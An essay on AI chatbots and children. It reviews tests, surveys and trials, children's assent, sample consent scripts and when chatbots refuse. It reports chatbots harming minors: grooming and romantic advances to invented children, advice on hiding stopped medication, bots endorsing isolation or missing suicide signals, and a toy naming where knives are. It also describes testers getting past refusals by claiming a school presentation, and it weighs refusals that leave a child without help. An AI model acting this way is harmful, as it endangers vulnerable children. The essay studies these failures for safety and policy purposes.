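| How risky are the systems? | Supporters of a ban want vendors to prove that companions are safe, while defenders of parental choice want documented harm before the law acts. The research-ethics approach grades each function separately. Rights advocates also count what children lose without access. |
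| Can a child agree? | Research ethics requires a child's assent but rarely treats it as enough. Rights advocates would let adolescents make decisions they understand, and defenders of parental choice would usually leave these to the parent. A ban allows neither to agree to a companion. |
| What should a chatbot refuse? | Supporters of a ban want it to refuse friendship and romance. Defenders of parental choice would let parents set many of the limits, and rights advocates want a named harm behind each refusal. |
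| When should a parent hear about a conversation? | Strict parental control favours broad access to chats. Rights advocates would narrow it as the child matures, with an exception for serious danger. |
| What do schools and vendors want from the child? | Supporters of a ban think profit corrupts simulated friendship beyond repair. Defenders of parental choice expect informed parents to resist the vendor, and the other two views rely more on outside scrutiny. |
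| How should a vendor establish age? | A ban for minors needs reliable age assurance. Defenders of parental choice would have parents mark a child's device, and rights advocates fear that checks will cost children privacy and access. |
| Who oversees the vendor? | Research ethics points to independent review before release, and supporters of a ban to legislators and prosecutors. Defenders of parental choice rely on parents and narrow laws, and rights advocates on published impact assessments and complaints that children can bring themselves. |

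## How much harm and how much benefit?

Most of what researchers know about chatbots and children comes from tests in which adults pose as children, for example as a 13-year-old, and score the chatbot's replies. These tests show what a chatbot can say to a child, but not how often it says such things to real users. Surveys cover real adolescents, but researchers have difficulty using them to separate a chatbot's effects from the troubles that led someone to use it. Randomised trials can separate the two, but so far most have been about schoolwork.

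### Adults posing as children

The starkest results come from tests of Character.ai in the months before it closed open-ended chat to minors. For the report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action and its partner, the Heat Initiative, set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Adult researchers talked for 15 minutes with each of 50 characters and told each one the child's age. They dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the other 26. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes.

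Of these replies, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or self-harm, 58 other risks to mental health, and 44 racism or hate speech. One character, a 34-year-old art teacher, told a 12-year-old that he had romantic feelings for her. Another told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. Filters cut off some sexual scenes, but one character then urged the girl to continue in a "private chat". When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back.

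The total is a poor measure of frequency because the researchers picked characters that would appeal to each child, kept the talkative ones, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They also counted replies, so one long seduction could add dozens to the total. But their main point, that the vendor's safeguards repeatedly failed on accounts registered to minors, doesn't depend on a rate.

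Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test for *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. They adapted three medical teaching cases about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. One researcher acted out each case with 25 popular chatbots, and two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

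| What the paediatricians looked for | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| A clinically appropriate reply | 83% | 22% |
| Recognition that the adolescent needed further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referral to a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |
| Empathy | 93% | 42% |

Companion chatbots scored far lower than general assistants even on empathy, although vendors advertise their warmth. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate precisely how often general assistants fail (anything from about 6% to 35% would fit the result), but the gap between the two is much too large to be chance. Nine of the 15 companions were officially for adults only, but that offers little protection because most of the 25 chatbots made no attempt to verify age, not even by asking for a date of birth.

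Companion and therapy bots also often fail to oppose bad ideas. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten such bots with bad ideas from three fictional teenagers. Nine supported a depressed teenager's plan to talk only to AI companions. Three supported a girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", apparently without recognising that she meant suicide.

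General assistants look worse when the tester presses them. The best survey of this work is *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) of Crisis Text Line, a US crisis service. It describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 44% of ChatGPT's replies to an invented 13-year-old who was harming herself contained harmful content. If the chatbot refused, the tester said the question was for a presentation or a friend, and often got an answer. Much of the difference from Brewster's results is probably because the invented 13-year-old kept asking for dangerous information, while Brewster's adolescents were looking for help.

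Long conversations are another weak point. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where the vendor offered them. The work took four months, according to Klein (2025) in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, and covered 13 mental-health conditions. The chatbots had become much better at handling explicit statements about suicide, but they did badly when signs of psychosis, mania or an eating disorder emerged over many messages. They explained symptoms as physical or lifestyle problems, or got sidetracked. Common Sense Media rated the risk "unacceptable", but it followed no real adolescents, so it could not tell whether a missed sign had hurt anyone.

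All these tests used products from 2025, and the vendors of the general assistants have since released newer models. Even the tests with invented adolescents that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed in August 2026 were mostly from 2025. Responses to explicit suicide prompts improved from one version to the next, so responses in long conversations may have improved too. Until someone runs the same scripts on the current models, a 2025 failure rate is weak evidence about what a child would encounter today.

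The evidence on therapy apps is more recent. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five of them. Wysa, one of the most popular, missed signs of psychiatric emergencies and had no human to step in. Earkick and Youper disappeared from the app stores during the test, which left more than 3 million users without support or a referral elsewhere. Alongside and Sonar, which schools provide, did much better. In simulated crises, a trained person reached the test account's guardian by phone within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media campaigns for tighter rules, and its testing institute takes money from some of the companies whose technology it evaluates, so readers have reason to suspect bias in both directions.

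Talking toys have received less scrutiny. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a bear made by FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards weakened as the conversations went on. Most worries about toys are less shocking. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a toy that told a 5-year-old to find the charger when its battery ran out. He began to search the house, and the toy never suggested asking an adult.

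### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.ai persona. His mother sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and, in their last exchange, urged him to "come home" to it. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed, but had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true. The case then settled, so no jury weighed the evidence.

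Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In their complaint against OpenAI, his parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note, and that the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the complaint, it says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both accounts are the parties' claims, not court findings.

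Later accounts tend to lose that distinction. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) reports Senate testimony by the parents of two teenagers that chatbots encouraged their sons' suicide plans. Zuromski and colleagues present the boys' cases as established fact, though they cite only a news story and the Raine family's foundation. The chat logs can prove what a chatbot wrote, but they can't establish whether a boy would have lived without it.

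A regulator may not need to settle whether a chatbot caused a death before acting. If ChatGPT did offer to draft a suicide note for a 16-year-old, that is reason enough to prevent it from doing so again, whatever else contributed to his death. Such cases are much weaker evidence of how dangerous chatbots are on average.

### Which came first, the chatbot or the distress?

The largest survey of harm covered a nationally representative sample of 3,466 US adolescents (Florida Atlantic University, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*). *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a September 2026 review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues, reports that 47.1% of them had experienced at least one harm from a chatbot. Among those surveyed, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

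*Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives the 47.1% as a share of chatbot users, not of all adolescents. Since 60.2% of the sample had used a chatbot, the share of all adolescents would be about 28%. The 47.1% also includes fairly mild experiences, such as a chatbot asking for personal information that the adolescent did not want to give. The 14.7% is hard to reconcile with tests in which general assistants usually handled explicit talk of suicide well. Some respondents may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement. Others may have given false answers for fun, which inflates estimates of rare events far more than common ones.

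A deeper problem with surveys of mood is that most measured people only once, so they can't show whether chatbot companionship makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning were less so. Either explanation could produce this result.

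Studies that measure the same people repeatedly provide somewhat better evidence. In a large study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. This is evidence against the simple view that dependence on AI worsens mental health, though the study measured dependence on AI in general, not only on companions. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed somewhat older students over three surveys. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness in the next survey, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, but it did not produce a stable estimate.

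In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how long to talk, so this result, like a survey's, cannot show whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

It seems fairly certain that a minority of adolescents develop a chatbot habit that hurts them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, describes a study of 318 Reddit posts about Character.ai by self-identified teenagers. Some wrote of lost sleep, falling grades and withdrawal from friends. People who post about such problems are not typical users, so the posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

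### Trials of tutors and reading partners

The evidence of benefit is strongest in education, where researchers have randomly assigned pupils to use an AI tool. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported one such trial in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). The World Bank ran another in Nigeria, and Google DeepMind ran one with the British tutoring company Eedi. Ying Xu and colleagues tested an AI reading partner with much younger children.

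| Trial | Children | Comparison | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils across all groups | Textbook and notes | Four 90-minute sessions | Practice scores 48% higher; exam scores without AI 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | The same trial | Textbook and notes | Four 90-minute sessions | Practice scores 127% higher; no clear difference in the exam |
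| World Bank, English lessons with Microsoft Copilot | Several hundred first-year senior secondary pupils | No extra lessons | Six weeks | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| Google DeepMind and Eedi, maths tutor | 165 pupils in UK secondary schools | Human tutors working by text | Part of a school term | 66% solved the first problem on the next topic, against 61% |
| Xu and colleagues, reading partner | 117 children aged 3 to 6 | An adult reader, with and without questions | One story | Questions improved comprehension about as much from the machine as from the adult |

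The Turkish trial is the most instructive because it compared two versions of the same model. The ordinary version worked like ChatGPT, and many pupils asked it for the answer. They did well while they could use it and badly once the researchers took it away, though they did not think they had learned less. For the tutor version, the researchers gave the model the correct solutions and instructed it to offer hints rather than answers. This removed the harm but did not measurably raise exam scores. A tutor can greatly raise practice scores without teaching anything extra, so a vendor's figures for problems solved inside its own app are weak evidence of learning.

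The more encouraging results come from studies in which adults supervised the children's use of AI. In Nigeria, teachers supervised the sessions, and the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may be due to the extra teaching. In the British trial, a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Parents can learn little from either result about how a chatbot would affect a 12-year-old using it alone at home.

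The reading partner asked questions that the researchers had written in advance, rather than generating its own with a language model. This made it safe but limited what it could do. The trial doesn't show that a toy that invents its own stories would teach as much or behave as well.

### Trials of therapy and company

Mental-health trials with minors provide much less evidence. A 2022 pilot of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, compared it with a waiting list in fewer than 20 depressed adolescents. It tested whether they would use the app and was too small to show whether they got better. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, Therabot, enrolled 210 people in the United States. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among its users, much more than among people on the waiting list. But all the participants were adults, and staff monitored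 the conversations. The benefits of such chatbots may also fade. JCOTS cites research in which depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the improvements were negligible by three months.

AJMC (2026) reports that 91.7% of US adolescents and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice found it helpful, but notes that chatbots' tendency to agree with users may explain some of this. Users might also find harmful advice helpful, as Clark's depressed teenager might have when nine bots endorsed the plan to see nobody.

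The case that companion personas are beneficial rests mostly on users' own reports. JCOTS cites a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly 40% of adolescent companion users said they had used social skills from the chatbot in real life. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review not specific to children, describes the evidence for reduced loneliness as preliminary where it comes from surveys or interviews and only "emerging" where it comes from experiments. Adolescents' self-reports would not persuade an ethics board that a persona offers a prospect of direct benefit.

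### The Philadelphia review

Paediatricians have tried to sort this evidence by age. In March 2026, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia published a review of 55 works on generative AI and children.

| Age | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Interactive stories that build vocabulary and language | Confusing AI with people and learning wrong ideas about how people relate |
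| 6 to 11 | Lessons fitted to the child; help with art and writing | Believing false information; letting AI do the homework |
| 12 and over | Learning to use AI well; choosing a college or career; perhaps less loneliness | Less time with people; bad replies about mental health or suicide |

The table lists hypotheses more than results. Nearly three dozen of the 55 works were peer-reviewed studies, and the rest included news articles, blog posts and pending bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is reshaping childhood* (2026). The lead author, Robert Grundmeier, told the newspaper that there was not yet much rigorous research and that he hoped more would allow concrete recommendations. The review's advice that parents look at AI content with their youngest children is sensible, but it is based on general knowledge of child development, not on trials of chatbots.

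How AI affects relationships and attachment is the least studied question, and it may be the most important one for companions and toys. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI. Only 5.26% of them explored it, which probably means 2 documents out of 38. The lab reviewed policy literature, so the figure doesn't measure how many experiments exist, but it does suggest that the organisations advising governments have mostly written about other topics.

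### Why nobody knows the rate of serious harm

Calculating the rate at which chatbots seriously harm children requires a count of the children harmed, a count of those who use chatbots, and an estimate of how many would have come to the same harm anyway. Nobody outside the chatbot companies has good figures for the first two, and nobody, including the companies, has the third.

Counting the adolescents who used chatbots and died by suicide doesn't show how many deaths chatbots caused. Well over a thousand Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide every year. If they use chatbots about as much as other adolescents do, several hundred of them will have been chatbot users even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. The count could just as easily miss deaths that chatbots did contribute to, because families can't report conversations they never found.

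Vendors' figures have the same gap. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that came to more than a million people a week. The estimate covers all ages and doesn't measure how many of these people were in danger because of ChatGPT.

Studies of ordinary size can't rule out rare harms. If researchers follow a group of children and see no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of children, at the usual 95% confidence level. A study of 3,000 adolescents with no cases would therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 adolescents with no cases.

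Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide, and they propose one. Researchers would recruit adolescents at high risk, for example from a psychiatric ward, and ask them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to. Participants could also share their chatbot transcripts, so researchers could see whether a particular kind of reply came before a bad night or a call to a therapist. Maheux and colleagues (2026) have already observed what young people type to AI, so recording real use is feasible. Such a study would show who gets worse after which conversations, though it would be too small to give a national rate.

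To estimate a national rate, researchers would need vendors to disclose how many minors use each product and for how long, and to let outside clinicians score a random sample of conversations with the names removed. Changes in the rules could help supply the missing comparison. Character.ai cut off its younger users in November 2025, and New York's restrictions start in January 2027, while many other states have nothing similar. Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm before and after each change, and between states. They might still find nothing, because even terrible harm to a few adolescents could be too rare to detect in data on the whole adolescent population.

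### Grading each function

Ethics boards grade risks without knowing exact rates, and the evidence here is good enough to do the same. The confidence column shows how likely each grade is to remain unchanged after better research.

| Function | Risk grade | Evidence of benefit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives hints and keeps to its subject | Minimal | Some gains, mostly with adults supervising | Moderate |
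| General assistant that hands over homework answers | Minimal for safety, but can set learning back | Better practice scores, worse exam scores | Moderate |
| Reading partner with prepared questions | Minimal | Better comprehension of one story | Moderate |
| Toy that talks freely | More than minimal until independent tests show that its filters hold in long sessions | Little beyond enjoyment | Low |
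| General assistant as confidant | More than minimal | Users call it helpful | Low, because the models change so fast |
| Romantic or best-friend persona | More than minimal | Self-reports | High |
| Therapy chatbot with no staff | More than minimal | Promising trials in adults, very little in minors | Moderate |
| Therapy chatbot with staff on call | More than minimal, though benefit might justify it | Good responses in simulated crises | Low |

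The grade for toys is stricter than research ethics alone suggested. Short, filtered play would still be minimal risk, but Kumma's filters failed, and a parent in a shop cannot tell whether another bear's filters will work. The grades handle one problem with homework help badly, because a pupil who learns less algebra suffers a real loss without ever being in danger.

We can be most confident that the romantic persona is harmful, even without counting the two deaths. A chatbot playing a 34-year-old teacher who confesses his love to a 12-year-old exposes a child to something that isn't part of an average child's daily life. The general assistant's harms and benefits are harder to judge because it did well in short tests but badly in long ones, and its vendor may replace it before anyone publishes the results.

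The assessment of therapy chatbots with staff on call is the most likely to improve, because trials could still show a direct benefit. A quick phone call in a simulated crisis shows that the safeguard works, but not that pupils become less depressed. A school district about to introduce such a service could test this fairly cheaply by randomly choosing half its schools to start a term later and comparing depression among pupils in the two groups in the meantime.

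## Can a child understand and agree?

Under research ethics standards, researchers should seek a child's assent even when the risk is minimal. A vendor that followed the same standard would have to ask before a fractions lesson as well as a therapy session. The child's answer means little unless they understand that the chatbot is a machine, that it can be wrong, that they may stop, and what happens to the words they type or say. Children can understand this without knowing how a language model works.

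Medical researchers use a similar list. *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies* (Cotrim, Granja and colleagues, 2021) describes full assent as a child explaining the study in their own words, knowing its risks, benefits and alternatives, and understanding that they can leave. Researchers often seem to settle for less. *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* (Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 79 studies that enrolled children. Only 28 gave a minimum age for assent, which ranged from 5 to 13, and only 13 reported what the researchers had told the children. Paediatric research therefore has a good definition of assent, but no standard procedure that a vendor could copy.

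### When children can decide about treatment

The classic study, *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982), put hypothetical medical decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21. *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (Billick, Burgert and colleagues, 2001) reports that the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults, while the 9-year-olds understood and reasoned less well but expressed preferences about as reasonable as everyone else's. A sensible choice is therefore weak evidence that a child has understood the decision.

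Later researchers tested children who had a real decision to make. *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2014) describes a Dutch team's interviews with 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for actual studies. The interviewer explains the study and checks four abilities: understanding the facts, appreciating what they mean for oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. This takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*. The team compared the interview results with the judgments of experts, who assessed the children's competence by the same four criteria.

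The interview matched the experts fairly well. If it were given to one child whom the experts considered competent and one whom they did not, the first would score higher about 78% of the time. Nine in ten of the children who passed were older than 9.6 years, and nine in ten of those who failed were younger than 11.2. These ages are less exact than they look because they predict the interview's result, which sometimes differed from the experts' judgment. In a pilot on genetic testing, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, 16 of 17 children passed a version of the interview, but the experts considered only 12 competent. The experts also disagreed with one another in most cases.

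*Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) recommends asking both the child and the parents for consent from the age of 12, and assessing children between 10 and 12 individually. It also reports that parents were more likely than experts to judge their own child competent, so a parent who ticks a box saying that a 9-year-old understands an app may well be wrong.

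In the largest study in this field, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Logical thinking reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations did so only after 18. Because the study covered so many countries, this gap is unlikely to be peculiar to the United States. However, the researchers compared people of different ages and did not follow the same people as they grew up.

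The ages of 11, 14 and 16 conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch interview assessed whether a child was competent to make one carefully explained decision, while Icenogle and colleagues compared young people's general mental abilities with those of adults. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* also points out that the abilities behind a medical decision mature at different times.

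### A calm interview and a late-night chat

Children in the Dutch study decided under good conditions. Children deciding whether to join a study generally get an explanation, time to think and a chance to talk to their parents. Hein and colleagues associate these conditions with "cold" thinking. Under strong emotion, people think "hot" and respond quickly and intuitively. Hein and colleagues suggest that a child who can decide about a drug trial may cope badly with a stressful encounter with other children.

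A 14-year-old might show in an afternoon interview that she understands a companion chatbot well enough to agree to use it. But she might also use it at one in the morning, when she is tired, upset and alone after a fight with her best friend, and every message gets a warm reply within seconds. Nobody asks her whether she wants to give a company a record of her private life. She types a little about the fight, then about her parents, then something she has told nobody. The relevant studies did not involve chatbots, but it seems fairly safe to infer from them that she would be less able to make an informed choice at that moment than in the interview.

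A vendor should therefore ask for permissions when the child is likely to be calm, and keep to those answers later. If the girl turned memory off on Sunday afternoon, the chatbot should not offer to turn it back on during a distressed conversation on Thursday night. But a request to stop should work at any time and in any mood, because a child too upset to weigh a privacy setting can still know that she wants to leave.

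Diekema doubts that even older adolescents should decide alone when the stakes are high. In Relias Media's *Ethical challenges in assessing adolescents' decision making capacity*, he criticizes ethicists for relying on studies some 35 years old to credit 14-year-olds with adult capacity. He argues that minors should not make a decision that we would not let their parents make for them. By that rule, a 15-year-old's agreement would not justify an AI feature so dangerous that parents should not be allowed to approve it.

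### What children think they are talking to

Many children know that a chatbot is a program but still treat it as a social being. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 and found this in eight of them. A child might explain that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favourite colour is. In 20 of the studies, children formed a relationship with the chatbot, treating it as a teacher, a teammate, a close friend or even a parent. When a chatbot stopped responding, some children decided that it was tired, scared or dead.

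An AI character's appearance made surprisingly little difference to whether children credited it with human qualities. They did so even in the ten studies whose characters were plainly not human, such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that fluent conversation may be enough by itself, so giving a toy a robot's face probably won't stop children from seeing it as human-like. Their findings about age are less certain. Romantic attachment and deliberate cruelty to a chatbot appeared only among adolescents, but both findings come from a single study. Few studies included children under 6, and most studies covered only one session or a few.

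The eight children aged 6 to 11 in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* began by asking the toys for their names, birthdays and favourite numbers. One girl was disappointed that hers had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to her at any time. The children also completed comics about things that might go wrong. In one comic, a toy revealed a child's secret to the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, and a girl decided to tell it no more secrets. In another, a toy asked for $4.99 a month to remember a child's friends, and a girl haggled with it over the price.

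These children blamed or bargained with the toy, although in real life a company would store the secret and set the price. The same study describes earlier research on voice assistants, which found that children worried about privacy but often did not know how the devices listened, or how they recorded and stored what they heard. Of the four things a child needs to understand, the hardest may be what happens to their words, because nothing in the conversation shows it.

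Whether children expect a chatbot to make mistakes depends partly on how they think it works. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* studied 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (mostly aged 8 to 14), who solved visual puzzles and then wrote whether AI could solve them, and how. About a third treated AI as inherently intelligent. One girl wrote that AI could do the puzzles "because they are really smart". Another third thought AI applied rules, often ones programmed by people, and slightly more thought it learned patterns from data.

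Nobody in grades 7 or 8 thought that AI was smart by nature. But only about 21 of the children were in those grades, so the true share who think so at that age could still be as high as one in seven. The children were also visiting a university science event, so they probably knew more about AI than most. A child who knows that a chatbot learned from data can still believe everything it writes.

Cotrim and colleagues questioned 52 patients aged 10 to 17 about a heart scan done during exercise. The patients understood nearly everything the doctor had told them, but were less sure that the scan might fail to explain their symptoms. Children may find it hard to accept that something so official can fail to give an answer. This matters for chatbots, which rarely decline to answer even when they should.

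### Do AI notices help?

Most school-age children already know what an AI notice tells them. Jayathilake and Ma found two studies in which children in middle childhood or older recognised a chatbot's disclaimers, and some could predict them. Preschoolers need the information most, but there is no sign that they can use it, though researchers have hardly studied them. If a talking bear says it is a machine, a 4-year-old may take this as one more thing the bear has told her about itself.

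Given older children's double view of AI, there is little reason to expect that telling them they are talking to a machine will do much either. Character.ai's warnings did not stop Sewell Setzer from becoming attached to its chatbot. A notice is still worth giving once, because a few children will be unsure and honesty is no burden on the vendor.

Repeatedly reminding a child that a chatbot isn't human might do harm. California's SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours when the vendor of a companion chatbot knows the user is a minor. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that such reminders can backfire, because an isolated person who hears again that their one source of support isn't human may feel even more alone. A boy who has just typed that nobody cares about him could read the reminder as confirmation. This argument is plausible, but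 it doesn't come from a trial with children, and omitting the reminders could let an unhealthy attachment grow.

A sensible compromise is to show the AI notice at the start of a conversation and at natural breaks, but never as the reply to a distressed message. The vendor could also use notices to tell children things they are less likely to know. For example, a 12-year-old reading advice about a rash would be helped more by "This answer may be wrong" than by another reminder that she is talking to a machine.

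### Asking more than once

Researchers have sought agreement even from children too young for a competence interview. *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood* (Wang and Liu, 2026) reports a 12-week trial of learning apps with 250 Chinese children aged 4 to 6. Research assistants explained the tablet games to each child with pictures, using simpler words for the 4-year-olds, and asked whether the child wanted to take part. Even after agreeing, a child who said no, left the activity area or persistently lost interest did not have to continue. If a child rubbed their eyes or asked to stop, the session ended at once.

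A toy without a camera cannot detect that a child has walked away, and adding one would harm privacy more than it was worth, but the toy can at least switch itself off after a silence. The only phrase that reliably stopped the toys in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* was "go to sleep". When a boy tried "go to bed", his toy kept suggesting activities, and he complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A child who cannot make a toy stop has not agreed to continue, so any ordinary way of saying stop should work, and so should an off switch that a 3-year-old can press.

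The first explanation a child gets should be short and written by people. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, suggest that language models could explain treatments to children in words that suit each child. They propose involving parents when the child is young and presuming that 16- and 17-year-olds can decide. But they leave judgements of competence to clinicians and ask whether a model might influence a child unduly. That risk is greater when a chatbot explains itself, because its vendor wants the child to say yes. A fixed text that children have tried out is safer than one the model makes up on the spot.

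A comprehension check shows whether an explanation worked only if a child could fail it. Billick and colleagues gave 69 outpatients aged 5 to 18 a questionnaire that asked, for example, why they had come to see the doctor. All but two passed, and the researchers suggested that the pass mark might need rethinking. Answering an open question without understanding is harder than ticking a box marked "I understand". A child who answers wrongly should hear the point again in different words. A child who still doesn't understand could use the chatbot with an adult present and memory off.

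A child who agreed to use a chatbot that forgets conversations has not agreed to use one that remembers them. The vendor should therefore ask again when it adds memory or voice, and make "no" as easy to press as "yes". It should not ask much more often than that, or children will learn to press whatever makes the question disappear, as adults do with cookie banners.

How much weight a child's agreement can carry changes with age. The age bands below are a judgement based on these studies, and many children will be ahead of or behind their band.

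| Age | What most can probably grasp | What their agreement could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | That they want to play, or want to stop | Whether to play now; a parent decides the rest |
| 7 to 11 | That it is a machine, but not reliably that it errs or who keeps their words | Whether to start, and a veto over memory and voice; a parent must also agree |
| 12 to 15 | All four points, if someone explains them well and the child is calm | Joint agreement with a parent to the product and to each new feature |
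| 16 and 17 | The same, with reasoning close to an adult's | Most settings, provided they choose them outside an emotional conversation |

### Two sample scripts

Both scripts are for a general assistant, and a vendor would have to change the details to match what it really does. For a 9-year-old, the text could appear one or two sentences at a time, with a button to hear it read aloud:

> I'm a computer program that can chat. I'm not a person or an animal, and nobody gets sad when you switch me off. Sometimes I get things wrong, even when I sound sure, so ask a grown-up about anything important. The company that runs me keeps what you type for 30 days, and people who work there might read it. Your parents can read it too. Please don't type your full name, your school or your address. If someone hurts you or you feel unsafe, tell a grown-up you trust. You can stop whenever you want by pressing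 the red button or typing "stop". Would you like to try?

If the child says yes, the AI system asks three questions: "What would you do if I told you that a berry was safe to eat?", "Who can read what you type?" and "How do you make me stop?" "Ask Mum" is a good answer to the first question, but a child who would eat the berry needs another explanation.

A 15-year-old can take in more, and will probably resent being talked down to:

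> This is an AI program, not a friend or a therapist, even if it sounds as if it knows you. It makes mistakes and can sound certain when it's wrong, so it's a good idea to check anything that matters, especially about your health. We keep your chats for 30 days, and some of our staff can read them. We don't use them to train our models. Your parents can see how long you spend here but not what you write. If you seem to be in serious danger, we may contact them. Memory is off. If you turn it on, the program will use things you told it before, and you can see and delete what it has stored. It's easy to share more than you meant to when you're tired or upset, so you can delete any chat afterwards. You can leave at any time, and we won't try to change your mind. Do you want to start?

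Here the check could include questions about who might read a message about a friend's secret and when the company would contact a parent. New York's limit on chatbot memory would require a vendor to drop most of the memory option there from January 2027.

If a vendor later offers memory to the 9-year-old, the AI could ask, "Do you want me to remember our stories next time? The company would have to keep them for longer." It should ask at the start of a visit, because a child in the middle of a story might agree just to find out how it ends. A parent would also have to agree.

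Vendors should test such scripts on children before relying on them, and ask the same questions again a week later. A child who answers correctly at first may have forgotten who can read her messages by the time she writes something private.

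## What should a chatbot say, and when should it refuse?

A 12-year-old with little food at home asks a chatbot how to steal some from a grocery store. If the chatbot only refuses, it avoids helping with a theft but doesn't help the child get food. Researchers who test chatbots for child safety have mostly counted that kind of refusal as a success, though many people who work with hungry children would consider it a failure.

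There are good reasons to refuse by default. A chatbot often can't tell whether a user is 9 or 16, or whether a question about pills is really for a school presentation. One wrong answer may kill a child, while a child who is refused can usually ask someone else. Vendors can also count refusals before releasing a product, which is much easier than finding out whether an answer helped anyone.

The second of these reasons is weakest for the children at most risk, who may have gone to the chatbot because they have nobody else to ask. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, because a chatbot can refuse a request without ending the conversation. It can decline to explain shoplifting and still tell the 12-year-old about free school meals and food banks.

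### What practitioners thought of the replies

In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) put this question to 19 people who work with vulnerable children, including social workers, teachers, therapists and psychologists. The team, most of them at Microsoft, wrote 12 messages, including the one about the grocery store, based on documented kinds of harm such as abuse, neglect and bullying. Each participant read two or three messages, each with replies from two chatbots, and said whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

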